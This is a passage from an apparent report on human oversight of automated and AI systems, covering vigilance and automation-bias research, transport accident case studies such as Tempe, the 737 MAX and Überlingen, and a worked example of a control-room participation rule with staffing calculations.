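Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means the person is guessing. The second property is the criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before objecting.

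Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in *The vigilance decrement* that when vigilance declines, a person may detect fewer signals because they have become less sensitive to them or more reluctant to respond. The distinction matters to a deployer because the remedies differ. A tired controller who can no longer tell a fault from normal operation needs a break or a better display, but one who has grown reluctant to object may need clearer instructions or a manager who stops complaining about unnecessary closures.

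Suppose a system errs once in 10,000 decisions, and its overseer catches 80% of the errors but wrongly objects to 1% of the correct outputs. This is a very good overseer, with a d′ of about 3.2. Over a million decisions, the results would be:

| | System wrong | System right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer objects | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| Overseer accepts | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

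Only 80 of the 10,079 interventions (0.8%) are justified. Even if the overseer caught every error, the share would still be just under 1%. For half of the interventions to be justified, the overseer could wrongly object to only about one in 12,500 correct outputs. Most interventions are unjustified because errors are so rare, and a more careful overseer cannot solve this problem.

The overseer can still be useful. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, the overseer prevents 80 errors but makes 9,999 needless interventions, or about 125 for each error prevented. That is worthwhile if an error means a collision with a stopped lorry and a needless intervention means a short queue, but not if a needless intervention means an emergency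 stop with standing passengers. If half of the overseer's correct interventions come too late, there are about 250 needless interventions for each error prevented.

The 80% is also optimistic. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more targets as the targets became rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In one version of the experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items, and the errors in the example are a thousand times rarer than that.

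Adding more people did not reduce the misses in that version, because a majority vote fails when most members make the same mistake. A rule that lets any one person object would catch more errors. Under that rule, two overseers working independently at the rates in the example would miss only 4% of errors, but would wrongly object to about 2% of correct outputs. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because both overseers become less watchful when errors are rare.

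Real overseers can also be much less sensitive than the one in the example. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They then revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. Noticing an error and acting on it are separate steps, as in the time condition.

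In the study *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants who stayed awake for long periods used automatic cues to look for undersea threats. They detected about 80% of the targets but also raised false alarms in 72% to 80% of cases with no target, so the hit rate alone would overstate their performance.

A much larger share of the overseer's interventions would be justified if software selected which outputs the overseer sees. Suppose it passes on 1,000 doubtful outputs from the million, and these include 90 of the 100 errors. At the same rates, the overseer would catch 72 errors and wrongly object to about nine correct outputs, so 89% of the interventions would be justified. This favours supervision by exception over approval of every output. However, nobody would check the other ten errors, and an independent safety system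 is most useful for catching these.

### Automation bias

Operators who rely too much on automation may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the system gave no alarm. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces the distinction between these two errors to automation research in the 1990s.

*Augmentation or erosion* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

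| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists were in the loop in the strictest sense because each had to decide on a rating, so the result weakens the claim that a human decision makes a system safe. It does not transfer directly to a tunnel, since a mammogram is much harder to judge than a clear picture of a lorry. But when the picture is unclear, a controller has as much reason as a radiologist to trust the system.

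People can also rely on automation too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier ship-steering experiment in which a decision aid gave the right advice 87% of the time, but participants followed it only 71% of the time. When they followed it, they passed the other ship at more than twice the distance as when they didn't. They were especially likely to reject advice to turn left, which went against the usual rule. Requiring a person to make every decision would still have left them free to make the worse choice.

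People do not necessarily judge a system by the mistakes that matter most. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked participants to rate an AI system that looked for people in images. They reasonably gave it lower ratings for missing people who were in danger, but they also did so when it missed people who were easy to see. They praised it for marking people they could not see themselves. This praise was fair because the system raised no false alarms in that experiment. On a real railway, an operator who can't see a person where the system marks one cannot immediately tell whether the detection is correct or a false alarm.

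### Awareness after passive monitoring

A controller who makes the routine decisions also builds a picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has only been watching may have to build that picture during the emergency.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested whether people notice and correct automation failures, using 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the participant decided whether to act. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups, the software failed on six of 30 conflicts, which participants had to notice and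 resolve themselves.

The students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts. An aircraft at 510 knots, the example speed in the simulation, covers about 3.2 kilometres in that time, roughly a third of the separation the students had to maintain. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many missed conflicts they resolved. The group that made its own decisions also raised more false alarms.

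This is good evidence for the pilots' view that people should keep making decisions, at least if they may have to take over. It doesn't show which arrangement is safer overall, because Griffiths and colleagues did not compare how well the two groups dealt with conflicts when the automation worked. The more automated system resolved 24 conflicts without help, and a group that responds faster to six failures could still do worse overall if it misses a few of those 24.

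Participants were also 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, and 1.4 times less likely for each such point of fatigue. A company that gives its remote supervisor more buses to watch should expect a similar effect, even if all the buses normally drive themselves.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who only monitor a process gradually lose their skill at controlling it. They make more corrections than necessary, and then cannot tell whether a problem comes from the original fault or from their own actions.

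Experiments with pilots support a narrower version of this argument. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even though some said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

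An hour of flying by hand may therefore be less useful to pilots than practice in working out what is wrong. The same probably applies to a tunnel controller, who is unlikely to forget how to use the button that closes a lane but may forget how to choose a diversion when the system doesn't suggest one.

More recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI fell to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients may explain some of the difference, but if most of it was due to loss of skill, that loss happened within months.

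### What has helped

The most reliable improvements are fairly simple changes to alerts. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual warning alone, though this comparison rests on five or fewer studies. People who could anticipate a request responded about half a second faster. An early alert that fog is building up could therefore help a shuttle's supervisor respond faster to a later request for help.

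Sterz and colleagues note that training has had less consistent results. Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. She also thought they should learn general strategies, because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. Operators of the systems that fail least may need the most training, since they get almost no practice on the job. The cost of that training could reduce what a company saves on staff by using the system.

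Varied work could also help. Aich and colleagues mention that building challenges into a controller's task can raise vigilance directly, which seems more useful than an alarm that only reports when vigilance drops. But variety can also distract. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a driving-simulator study with 32 participants, found that mixing side tasks and frequently switching between them significantly affected how people took over. The extra work should probably concern the same tunnel or the same buses, so that the person learns more about the situation.

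Deliberately planting errors is a more contentious remedy. The prevalence effect suggests that people would catch more real errors if they saw errors more often, and baggage screeners are already shown false images of weapons for this reason. But Bainbridge warned that an artificially high failure rate would destroy the operator's trust in the system. A deployer can avoid most of this problem by telling the controller immediately after each planted error that it was a test, and by never planting one that could affect traffic.

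Explanations have had mixed results. Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a ship on a screen with the help of an aid that was right in 28 of 32 cases. The students learned beforehand which factors the aid used, and they followed its advice more often and performed better than participants in an earlier experiment. But the aid now also took account of the rules of navigation, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. In a second experiment, half of the participants also saw the aid's confidence level for each recommendation, but this did not help them.

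Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explaining what automation was doing improved accuracy but also made people depend on it more. The extra dependence helps only when the system is right. *From model failure to system harm* describes a trial with 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. Providers should not assume that adding a confidence score or highlighting part of a camera image is enough to prevent automation bias.

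A plain warning may do more, since in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people who had been told that the AI could make mistakes adopted less of its bias. This gives some support to Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias, a requirement that otherwise looks rather weak. Another approach is to withhold some of the AI's recommendations, so that the person has to make a judgement before seeing one.

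### From simulators to control rooms

Most of these experiments differ from work in a control room in ways that affect the results. Participants in takeover studies knew that they were in an experiment, as Martens and Zhang point out, and probably expected something to happen. The students in the air traffic control task met six failures in 90 minutes. A professional who meets one a year has far less reason to be ready, so the experiments may well underestimate how long people take to respond.

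Professionals also have advantages that students lack. Experience reduced the radiologists' errors, although it did not eliminate them, and a real controller has colleagues, a licence to protect and much better knowledge of normal traffic. People also sometimes keep a system working by adapting to something its designers overlooked, and few experiments give them a chance to do so. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, calls this variability an indispensable asset.

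Real-world measurements are also mixed. Liang and colleagues describe 1,143 takeovers, reported by four vehicle manufacturers, that took 1.14 seconds on average. This is less than half the average that Zhang and colleagues found, mainly in simulators. The people, cars and situations were different, so this does not prove that ordinary drivers are faster on real roads. Comparisons within one experiment, such as between a sound and a visual warning, are likely to apply to other settings better than absolute times do.

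The evidence is thinnest for railways. *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train* tested warnings for the driver of an automated train, but none of its participants had driven a high-speed train professionally. They also had to concentrate for only 20 minutes, whereas real journeys usually last an hour or more. Even in air traffic control, most of the studies that Aich and colleagues reviewed had only 10 to 30 participants, and laboratory results are still far from becoming usable tools.

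Waiting for real errors would be a slow way to close this gap. A tunnel system that makes 500 decisions a day and errs once in 10,000 would produce one error about every 20 days. A road authority would need about five and a half years to see how its controllers dealt with 100 errors.

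## What happened in transport when people had to intervene

Accident investigations provide some of this evidence sooner. Investigators can often establish to the second what a person could see, what they did and how much time they had.

| Event | Who had to intervene | Automation involved |
|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, 2002 | Air traffic controller and two flight crews | Conventional |
| Qantas Flight 72, 2008 | Flight crew | Conventional |
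| Washington Metro, 2009 | Train driver | Conventional |
| Tempe, 2018 | Test driver | Included machine learning |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Two flight crews | Conventional |
| San Francisco, 2025 | Remote assistants | Included machine learning |

The cases involving conventional software still matter for AI oversight, because a pilot with ten seconds to act needs working controls and correct information whatever kind of software has failed. They are weaker evidence about errors typical of machine learning, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle.

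### Tempe: a monitor who was not watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

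| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Test driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency but suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
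| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The driver got no alert when the delay began, although Uber was relying on her to brake.

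The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. That was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but it left little margin, since drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average, often after a warning.

The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road. She was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. They also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and that kind of repetition makes people who monitor a system complacent.

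Critics of supervision can reasonably cite this crash, but it supports independent automatic protection at least as strongly. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When a British research centre recreated the crash on a test track, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber told investigators that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That claim is weaker evidence because Uber made it about a crash it had already studied.

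### The 737 MAX: an override that was hard to use in time

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air, according to the Samoa Observer's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. During development, Boeing increased the most MCAS could move the tail each time it activated from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Indonesia's investigators concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design with redundancy, the Anchorage Daily News (2019) reported.

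On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS began pushing the nose down soon after take-off. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the electric trim switches, which reversed its movement of the tail. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

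Two other switches would have cut power to the tail motor, but the crew did not use them. The Independent quotes the investigators' finding that the manuals and training left out MCAS, which made the problem hard to diagnose. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly within three seconds and had never tested repeated activations in a simulator.

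The pilot's website Code7700 is more critical of the crew, and describes the fault as apparently "a simple case of runaway nose down pitch trim". The crew also had a stall warning shaking the captain's control column and speed and altitude readings that disagreed, so the fault was less simple in the cockpit than it may look on a flight recorder graph.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew more, because Boeing had issued guidance after the first crash. On 10 March 2019, MCAS first pushed the aircraft's nose down at 05:40:00 UTC. The first officer called for the cut-out switches 35 seconds later, and the crew used them. But the aircraft was flying so fast, with its engines still at take-off power, that the pilots could not move the tail back with the manual wheel. They appear to have restored electric power at about 05:43:11. MCAS activated again nine seconds later, and the aircraft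 crashed within half a minute, killing 157 people.

The Ethiopian crew found the right override, but it left them with a physical task they could not complete. Cutting the power stopped MCAS but did not bring the aircraft to what Article 14 calls "a safe state". The design would still have passed a test that only checked whether the switches cut the power.

MCAS is also a warning to supporters of automatic protection, since it acted without anyone's approval. Boeing later changed it to activate only if two sensors agreed, and only once for each erroneous reading, and limited its effect so that pilots could overcome it by pulling the control column. These changes made the automation less likely to fail and easier for pilots to handle when it did.

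### Überlingen: two opposite instructions

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Both aircraft carried TCAS, conventional collision-avoidance equipment that coordinates its advice so that one crew climbs and the other descends. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, describes the sequence of events.

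| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:49 | Latest time for a normal descent instruction that would keep the aircraft properly separated |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
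| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller misses the message |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The controller was working alone at two desks and on two radio frequencies while a colleague rested. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode, which disabled a visual alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Nobody had told the controller the alert was off. He was also trying to phone another airport about a delayed flight, but the backup telephone system had failed.

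In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties that night twice pointed out that TCAS advised a climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice but elsewhere described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent as immediate causes. It also cited contradictory international rules and managers who had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years.

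The controller's instruction could still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also directed the Boeing to descend. Either safeguard could have worked alone, but together they were dangerous because the controller had no display of the TCAS advice and the crew had no clear rule on which to follow.

This case counts against the view that human judgement should always prevail, because the commander chose a human's instruction over a machine's that was based on better information. It does not show that pilots should have no say, since the Boeing crew carried out their TCAS advice by hand and began to respond within about two seconds. The case supports giving the machine's instruction fixed priority in one narrow kind of emergency, in which equipment on both aircraft coordinates the response faster than people can.

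International rules now give TCAS advice priority over a controller's instruction, as Code7700 notes, but crews have not always followed them. In 2013, Swiss investigators reported on a near miss in which one crew initially followed TCAS but then obeyed air traffic control. The two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles (about 1.1 kilometres) horizontally. Crews evidently need to practise the rule as well as know it.

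### San Francisco: many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA. Traffic signals went dark while Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying passengers, and the people who had to intervene faced a queue.

The taxis can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some taxis stood in the road for longer than planned and added to the congestion.

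Accounts differ on when the trouble began. According to Lightsource, a resident complained about a stalled Waymo at around 2:30 p.m., but Waymo says the marked rise in requests began at about 5 p.m. Waymo paused the service as the power cut continued, and announced the following evening that it would resume.

The authorities' account is more critical. At a hearing in March, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The city's transport agency, SFMTA, described three events in which driverless vehicles directly affected the fire department's response, but acknowledged that city records did not give a full picture. In January, Waymo had told state regulators of only a "small number" of cases in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles.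 It withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

A simple calculation with invented numbers explains how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose ten assistants each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. At 300 requests an hour, hardly any car has to wait. If the rate triples to 900, the backlog grows by 300 requests an hour. After one hour, a new request waits

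300 ÷ 600 = 0.5 hours

The centre would need 15 assistants to keep up, and more to clear the backlog. A power cut can cause such a surge because it gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants released them could matter. A system that handles each request separately may clear a car that is still blocked by another. The safety researcher Philip Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

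People usually supervised these cars by exception, but each car that asked for confirmation had to wait for a person to answer. The wait was tolerable while answers came promptly. Once they came late, stopping was no longer a safe state for the city's traffic, even if each car stood still as designed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the concern that blocked roads could lead to deaths in an earthquake or fire.

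Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark signals more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Whether this is wise depends on how often assistants had told a car not to proceed, a figure Waymo did not include in its public account. If they rarely did, the checks mostly caused delay, but if they often did, the company needs good evidence that the new software recognises the same dangers.

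Some errors never reach a human operator because the vehicle does not request help. Illegally passing a school bus can be one of them, and in January 2026 US federal investigators opened an inquiry into Waymo vehicles that had done so.

### Washington: when automatic train protection failed

On 22 June 2009, the automatic protection on the Washington Metro failed, and a train running under automatic control hit a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Faulty track equipment had not detected the stationary train, so the control system kept the other one moving. The moving train's driver applied the emergency brake when the train ahead came into view, but it was too late to prevent the collision. Nine people died, including the driver.

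Control-room staff had little chance of spotting the fault in advance. The metro's monitoring system produced thousands of track-equipment alarms a week, too many for anyone to pick out the dangerous one, and investigators found that staff had become used to the alarms.

Four years earlier, drivers on the same metro had braked by hand and avoided a collision after a similar detection failure. The metro then developed a better test for such faults but did not use it consistently. It missed the chance the drivers had given it to fix the equipment, so another driver had to deal with the problem in a few seconds.

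### Qantas Flight 72: a successful recovery

Crews also recover from automation faults that could easily have ended worse. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that one of the three units supplying flight data began to produce false values at 04:40:26 UTC.

The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took over. His speed and altitude readings were fluctuating, so he used the standby instruments and the first officer's display instead. Contradictory warnings kept sounding, but none indicated a problem with the flight controls.

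At 04:42:27, the flight-control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Once it responded, he returned it to its assigned height. It had lost 690 feet. A second, milder dive followed at 04:45:08. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed at 05:32.

At least 119 people were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts. The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate. It credited the crew only "in part" for the limited loss of height, in a passage quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Airbus A330-303, VH-QPA 7 October 2008*. The automation also stopped issuing the faulty command in less than two seconds.

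The recovery supports keeping skilled people at the controls. It also shows that they need independent instruments, a colleague to help and enough height to recover, all of which the captain had. No pilot could have prevented the first injuries, because they happened while the aircraft was not responding. Airbus dealt with the cause by issuing a new crew procedure eight days later and then redesigning the algorithm.

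In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on another A330, Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected as designed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a startled pilot, flying in turbulence, inadvertently raised the nose steeply. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The crew had working controls but did not recognise what was happening to the aircraft.

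### Why accident reports cannot give a success rate

These cases don't show that people usually fail, because investigators look into nearly every fatal airline crash, while a fault that a pilot corrects in three seconds may be recorded only as a line in a maintenance log.

If investigators report failures more often than successes, readers can't work out from the reports alone how often people intervene successfully. Suppose people have to intervene 1,000 times and succeed 990 times, and investigators publish reports on all ten failures but only five of the successes. The success rate in those 15 reports would be 33%, although the true rate was 99%. If people instead had to intervene only 25 times and succeeded 15 times, reports on all ten failures and five successes would again give 33%, but the true rate would be 60%.

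Some successes become known only because of a later accident. The day before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, the same aircraft had the same malfunction with a different crew. A third pilot in the cockpit helped them deal with it, and they landed safely. In Fortune (2018), the former airline pilot John Cox asked why one crew had coped and the next had not. Having an extra person with no flying duties is a plausible part of the answer, but two flights are too few to establish this. After the Air France crash, investigators studied 13 earlier flights with similar false speed readings, all of which had landed safely.

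Failures of attention also go unrecorded when no crash follows. Earlier in the Tempe trip, the test driver looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, but nobody was crossing. If she had finished her shift safely, Uber could have recorded the whole trip as successful supervision.

Even good exposure data may not show how often human intervention succeeds. The ATSB found that the Airbus design flaw had affected the flight path on only one flight in more than 28 million flight hours. That is evidence of how rarely the flaw caused a dive, but not of how often a crew would recover from one. In San Francisco, the public figures cover signals crossed and cars stopped, but not the total number of requests or how many of the assistants' answers were wrong.

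## How participation rules can be written and tested

A participation rule specifies when a person must take part in a decision, what power they have, how long they have to respond, and what happens if they don't. A road authority can write these rules in advance and test whether its controllers can follow them, since an accident report would come too late to help it judge how they will cope.

The AI Act neither uses this term nor requires such a document. The template below draws on the legal duties, design proposals and accidents discussed so far. Article 14 covers the person's power and information, but it leaves the provider and the deployer to decide how long the person has to respond and what happens if they don't.

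| Part | What the rule specifies | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A measurable event that calls for a person | Staff get used to thousands of alarms, as on the Washington Metro |
| Responsible person | One role at any given moment | Two people each think the other is dealing with it |
| Power | What the person may do without asking | A controller phones a manager while the queue grows |
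| Information shown | What the person must see before deciding | A controller approves a proposal without a camera picture |
| Time limit | A deadline based on the hazard | The right decision comes too late |
| Action if nobody responds | The state the system enters by itself | Cars wait in the road, as in San Francisco |
| Priority in a conflict | Whose instruction prevails | Two safeguards work against each other, as at Überlingen |
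| Record and review | What the logs contain, who reads them and when | A near miss teaches nobody anything |

It is best to start with what the system will do if nobody responds. If that action is safe, a late answer causes some traffic delay. If it isn't, the authority depends on somebody answering every time. The trigger should be something software can measure, such as "a queue within 60 metres of the tram crossing", because "unusual traffic" is too vague.

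One system may need several rules. For example, a controller can have five minutes to judge a new signal timing but no role in the first second after a sensor fails.

### Informing and consulting the controllers

Article 26(7) obliges employers to tell affected workers and their representatives, before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, that the workers will be "subject to the use" of the system. This wording fits software that draws up rosters better than software that a controller supervises. But a signal-control system that assigns alerts and logs how fast each controller answers clearly affects the controllers too, and an authority would gain little by arguing that it does not.

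The article requires employers to inform workers but not to consult them. The directive on safety at work does require employers, including most public ones, to consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect their health and safety. That duty covers the number of alerts a controller has to handle in a night. In Germany, works councils also have a say over equipment that can monitor employees' performance, and staff councils in public bodies have similar rights. A German authority would therefore normally need an agreement before it logged individual response times.

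Controllers could improve the rule a good deal because they know which junctions raise pointless alerts, how often the phone interrupts them, and whether the provider's estimate of 90 seconds per alert is realistic on a wet Friday evening. The authority could ask them to record interruptions for two weeks, then try the draft rule on a few past incidents before anyone programs it.

Controllers may want long time limits and light workloads, and managers may want fewer staff. They can negotiate over breaks, staffing and the use of logs, but not over the time limit, because the hazard determines it. If controllers show that they cannot meet the limit, the authority has to add staff, reduce the number of alerts or automate the response. The tram company and the fire brigade should also see the draft, since the priority clause affects them and neither has a seat on the staff council.

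### Staffing for 120 junctions

Suppose an AI system controls the traffic lights at 120 junctions for a road authority that is a critical entity, so the system is high-risk. Each junction raises one alert every two hours, and each alert takes a controller 90 seconds on average. The control room gets 60 alerts an hour:

60 × 90 seconds = 5,400 seconds = 1.5 hours of work per hour

Three controllers would be busy half the time. That sounds comfortable, but alerts don't arrive at even intervals, so some come in while all three are busy. Call centres estimate the share that has to wait with the Erlang C formula. With three controllers and a workload of a hours per hour, it is

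share that waits = W ÷ (1 + a + a²/2 + W), where W = (a³/6) × 3 ÷ (3 − a)

For a = 1.5, W is 1.125 and the share is 1.125 ÷ 4.75, or about 24%. The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently and that some take much longer than others. The table gives the results for other staffing levels.

| Controllers | Time busy | Alerts that have to wait | Average wait for those alerts | Alerts nobody opens within two minutes |
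|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 7% | 36 seconds | 0.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 24% | 1 minute | 3% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 3 minutes | 33% |
| 1 | Always | A growing backlog | Keeps rising | Nearly all |

When one of the three controllers takes a break, the share of late alerts therefore rises from 3% to 33%. A rule that works with three controllers has to specify what happens when only two are on duty. The authority could bring in a relief controller or take 40 junctions out of AI control. The other 80 junctions would produce one hour of work per hour, so each of the two controllers would again be busy half the time.

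A tenfold surge brings 600 alerts an hour, which take 15 hours of work. Three controllers can handle only 120 of them in that time, so after an hour 480 are waiting and a new alert waits four hours. The authority would need 15 controllers just to keep up, and 30 for each to be busy half the time. No authority keeps 30 people on shift for a surge that may come one evening a year, so the rule needs an automatic fallback.

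The fallback also needs its own trigger, and eight waiting alerts is a reasonable threshold. At the normal rate, eight or more alerts would be waiting for only about a minute a day in total, so the trigger would seldom trip by chance. In a tenfold surge, the queue would reach eight in little more than a minute, so it would trip early.

### The full rule

In this example, the AI system may change green times by itself within limits that the authority's engineers have approved. Each junction also has a fixed timing plan stored in its roadside cabinet, along with conventional equipment that prevents conflicting green lights. The numbers are illustrative, and another city would have to work out its own.

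1. Trigger: The system raises an alert when it proposes green times outside the approved limits, or when the cameras and road sensors at a junction disagree for 30 seconds. Until a controller approves a proposal, the system stays within the limits. If the sensors disagree, the junction switches to its fixed plan at once, and the alert asks whether to restore AI control.
2. Responsible person: Each alert goes to the first free controller, who is responsible for it until they decide or a colleague accepts it. The shift supervisor is responsible for alerts that nobody has opened.
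3. Power: The controller may approve the proposal, choose another approved plan, select the fixed plan or end AI control at that junction. None of this requires permission. The supervisor may do the same at all 120 junctions.
4. Information shown: The screen first shows the live camera picture, then the proposal, the reason for it, any failed sensors and the time left.
5. Time limit: A controller opens the alert within two minutes and decides within five minutes of its arrival. The authority uses these limits only for hazards that allow that much time and leave enough for the new signal plan to take effect. For anything faster, the junction acts first and informs the controller afterwards.
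6. Action if nobody responds: If either limit passes, the junction switches to its fixed plan and the alert stays on the list. If eight alerts are waiting, every junction with an open alert does the same, and the system groups new alerts by cause. Controllers then deal with the 12 priority junctions, which are those at tram crossings, the hospital and the tunnel. Only the supervisor may restore AI control, ten junctions at a time. If a third controller is absent for more than ten minutes without relief, 40 junctions switch to their fixed plans.
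7. Priority in a conflict: The equipment that prevents conflicting greens always prevails. After that come a route for emergency vehicles, the supervisor's instruction, the controller's instruction and the AI system's proposal, in that order.
8. Record and review: The log shows when each alert reached the screen, when a controller opened it, what they saw and decided, and how long the queue was ten minutes later. A traffic engineer and a controllers' representative review late and rejected alerts every week, and every surge within five days. Managers may not use the log to rank individual controllers. The authority repeats its trial after any update that changes the triggers or the limits.

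The surge clause gives controllers a workload they can finish. They check 12 priority junctions instead of answering 600 questions. At 90 seconds per junction, this takes one controller 18 minutes, or three controllers six minutes. The other junctions run less efficiently in the meantime.

This rule does not help when a power cut causes the surge, because signals without electricity cannot run a fixed plan. For that case, the authority needs batteries at the priority junctions or an agreement with the police about who directs traffic there.

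### Oversight layers in air traffic control

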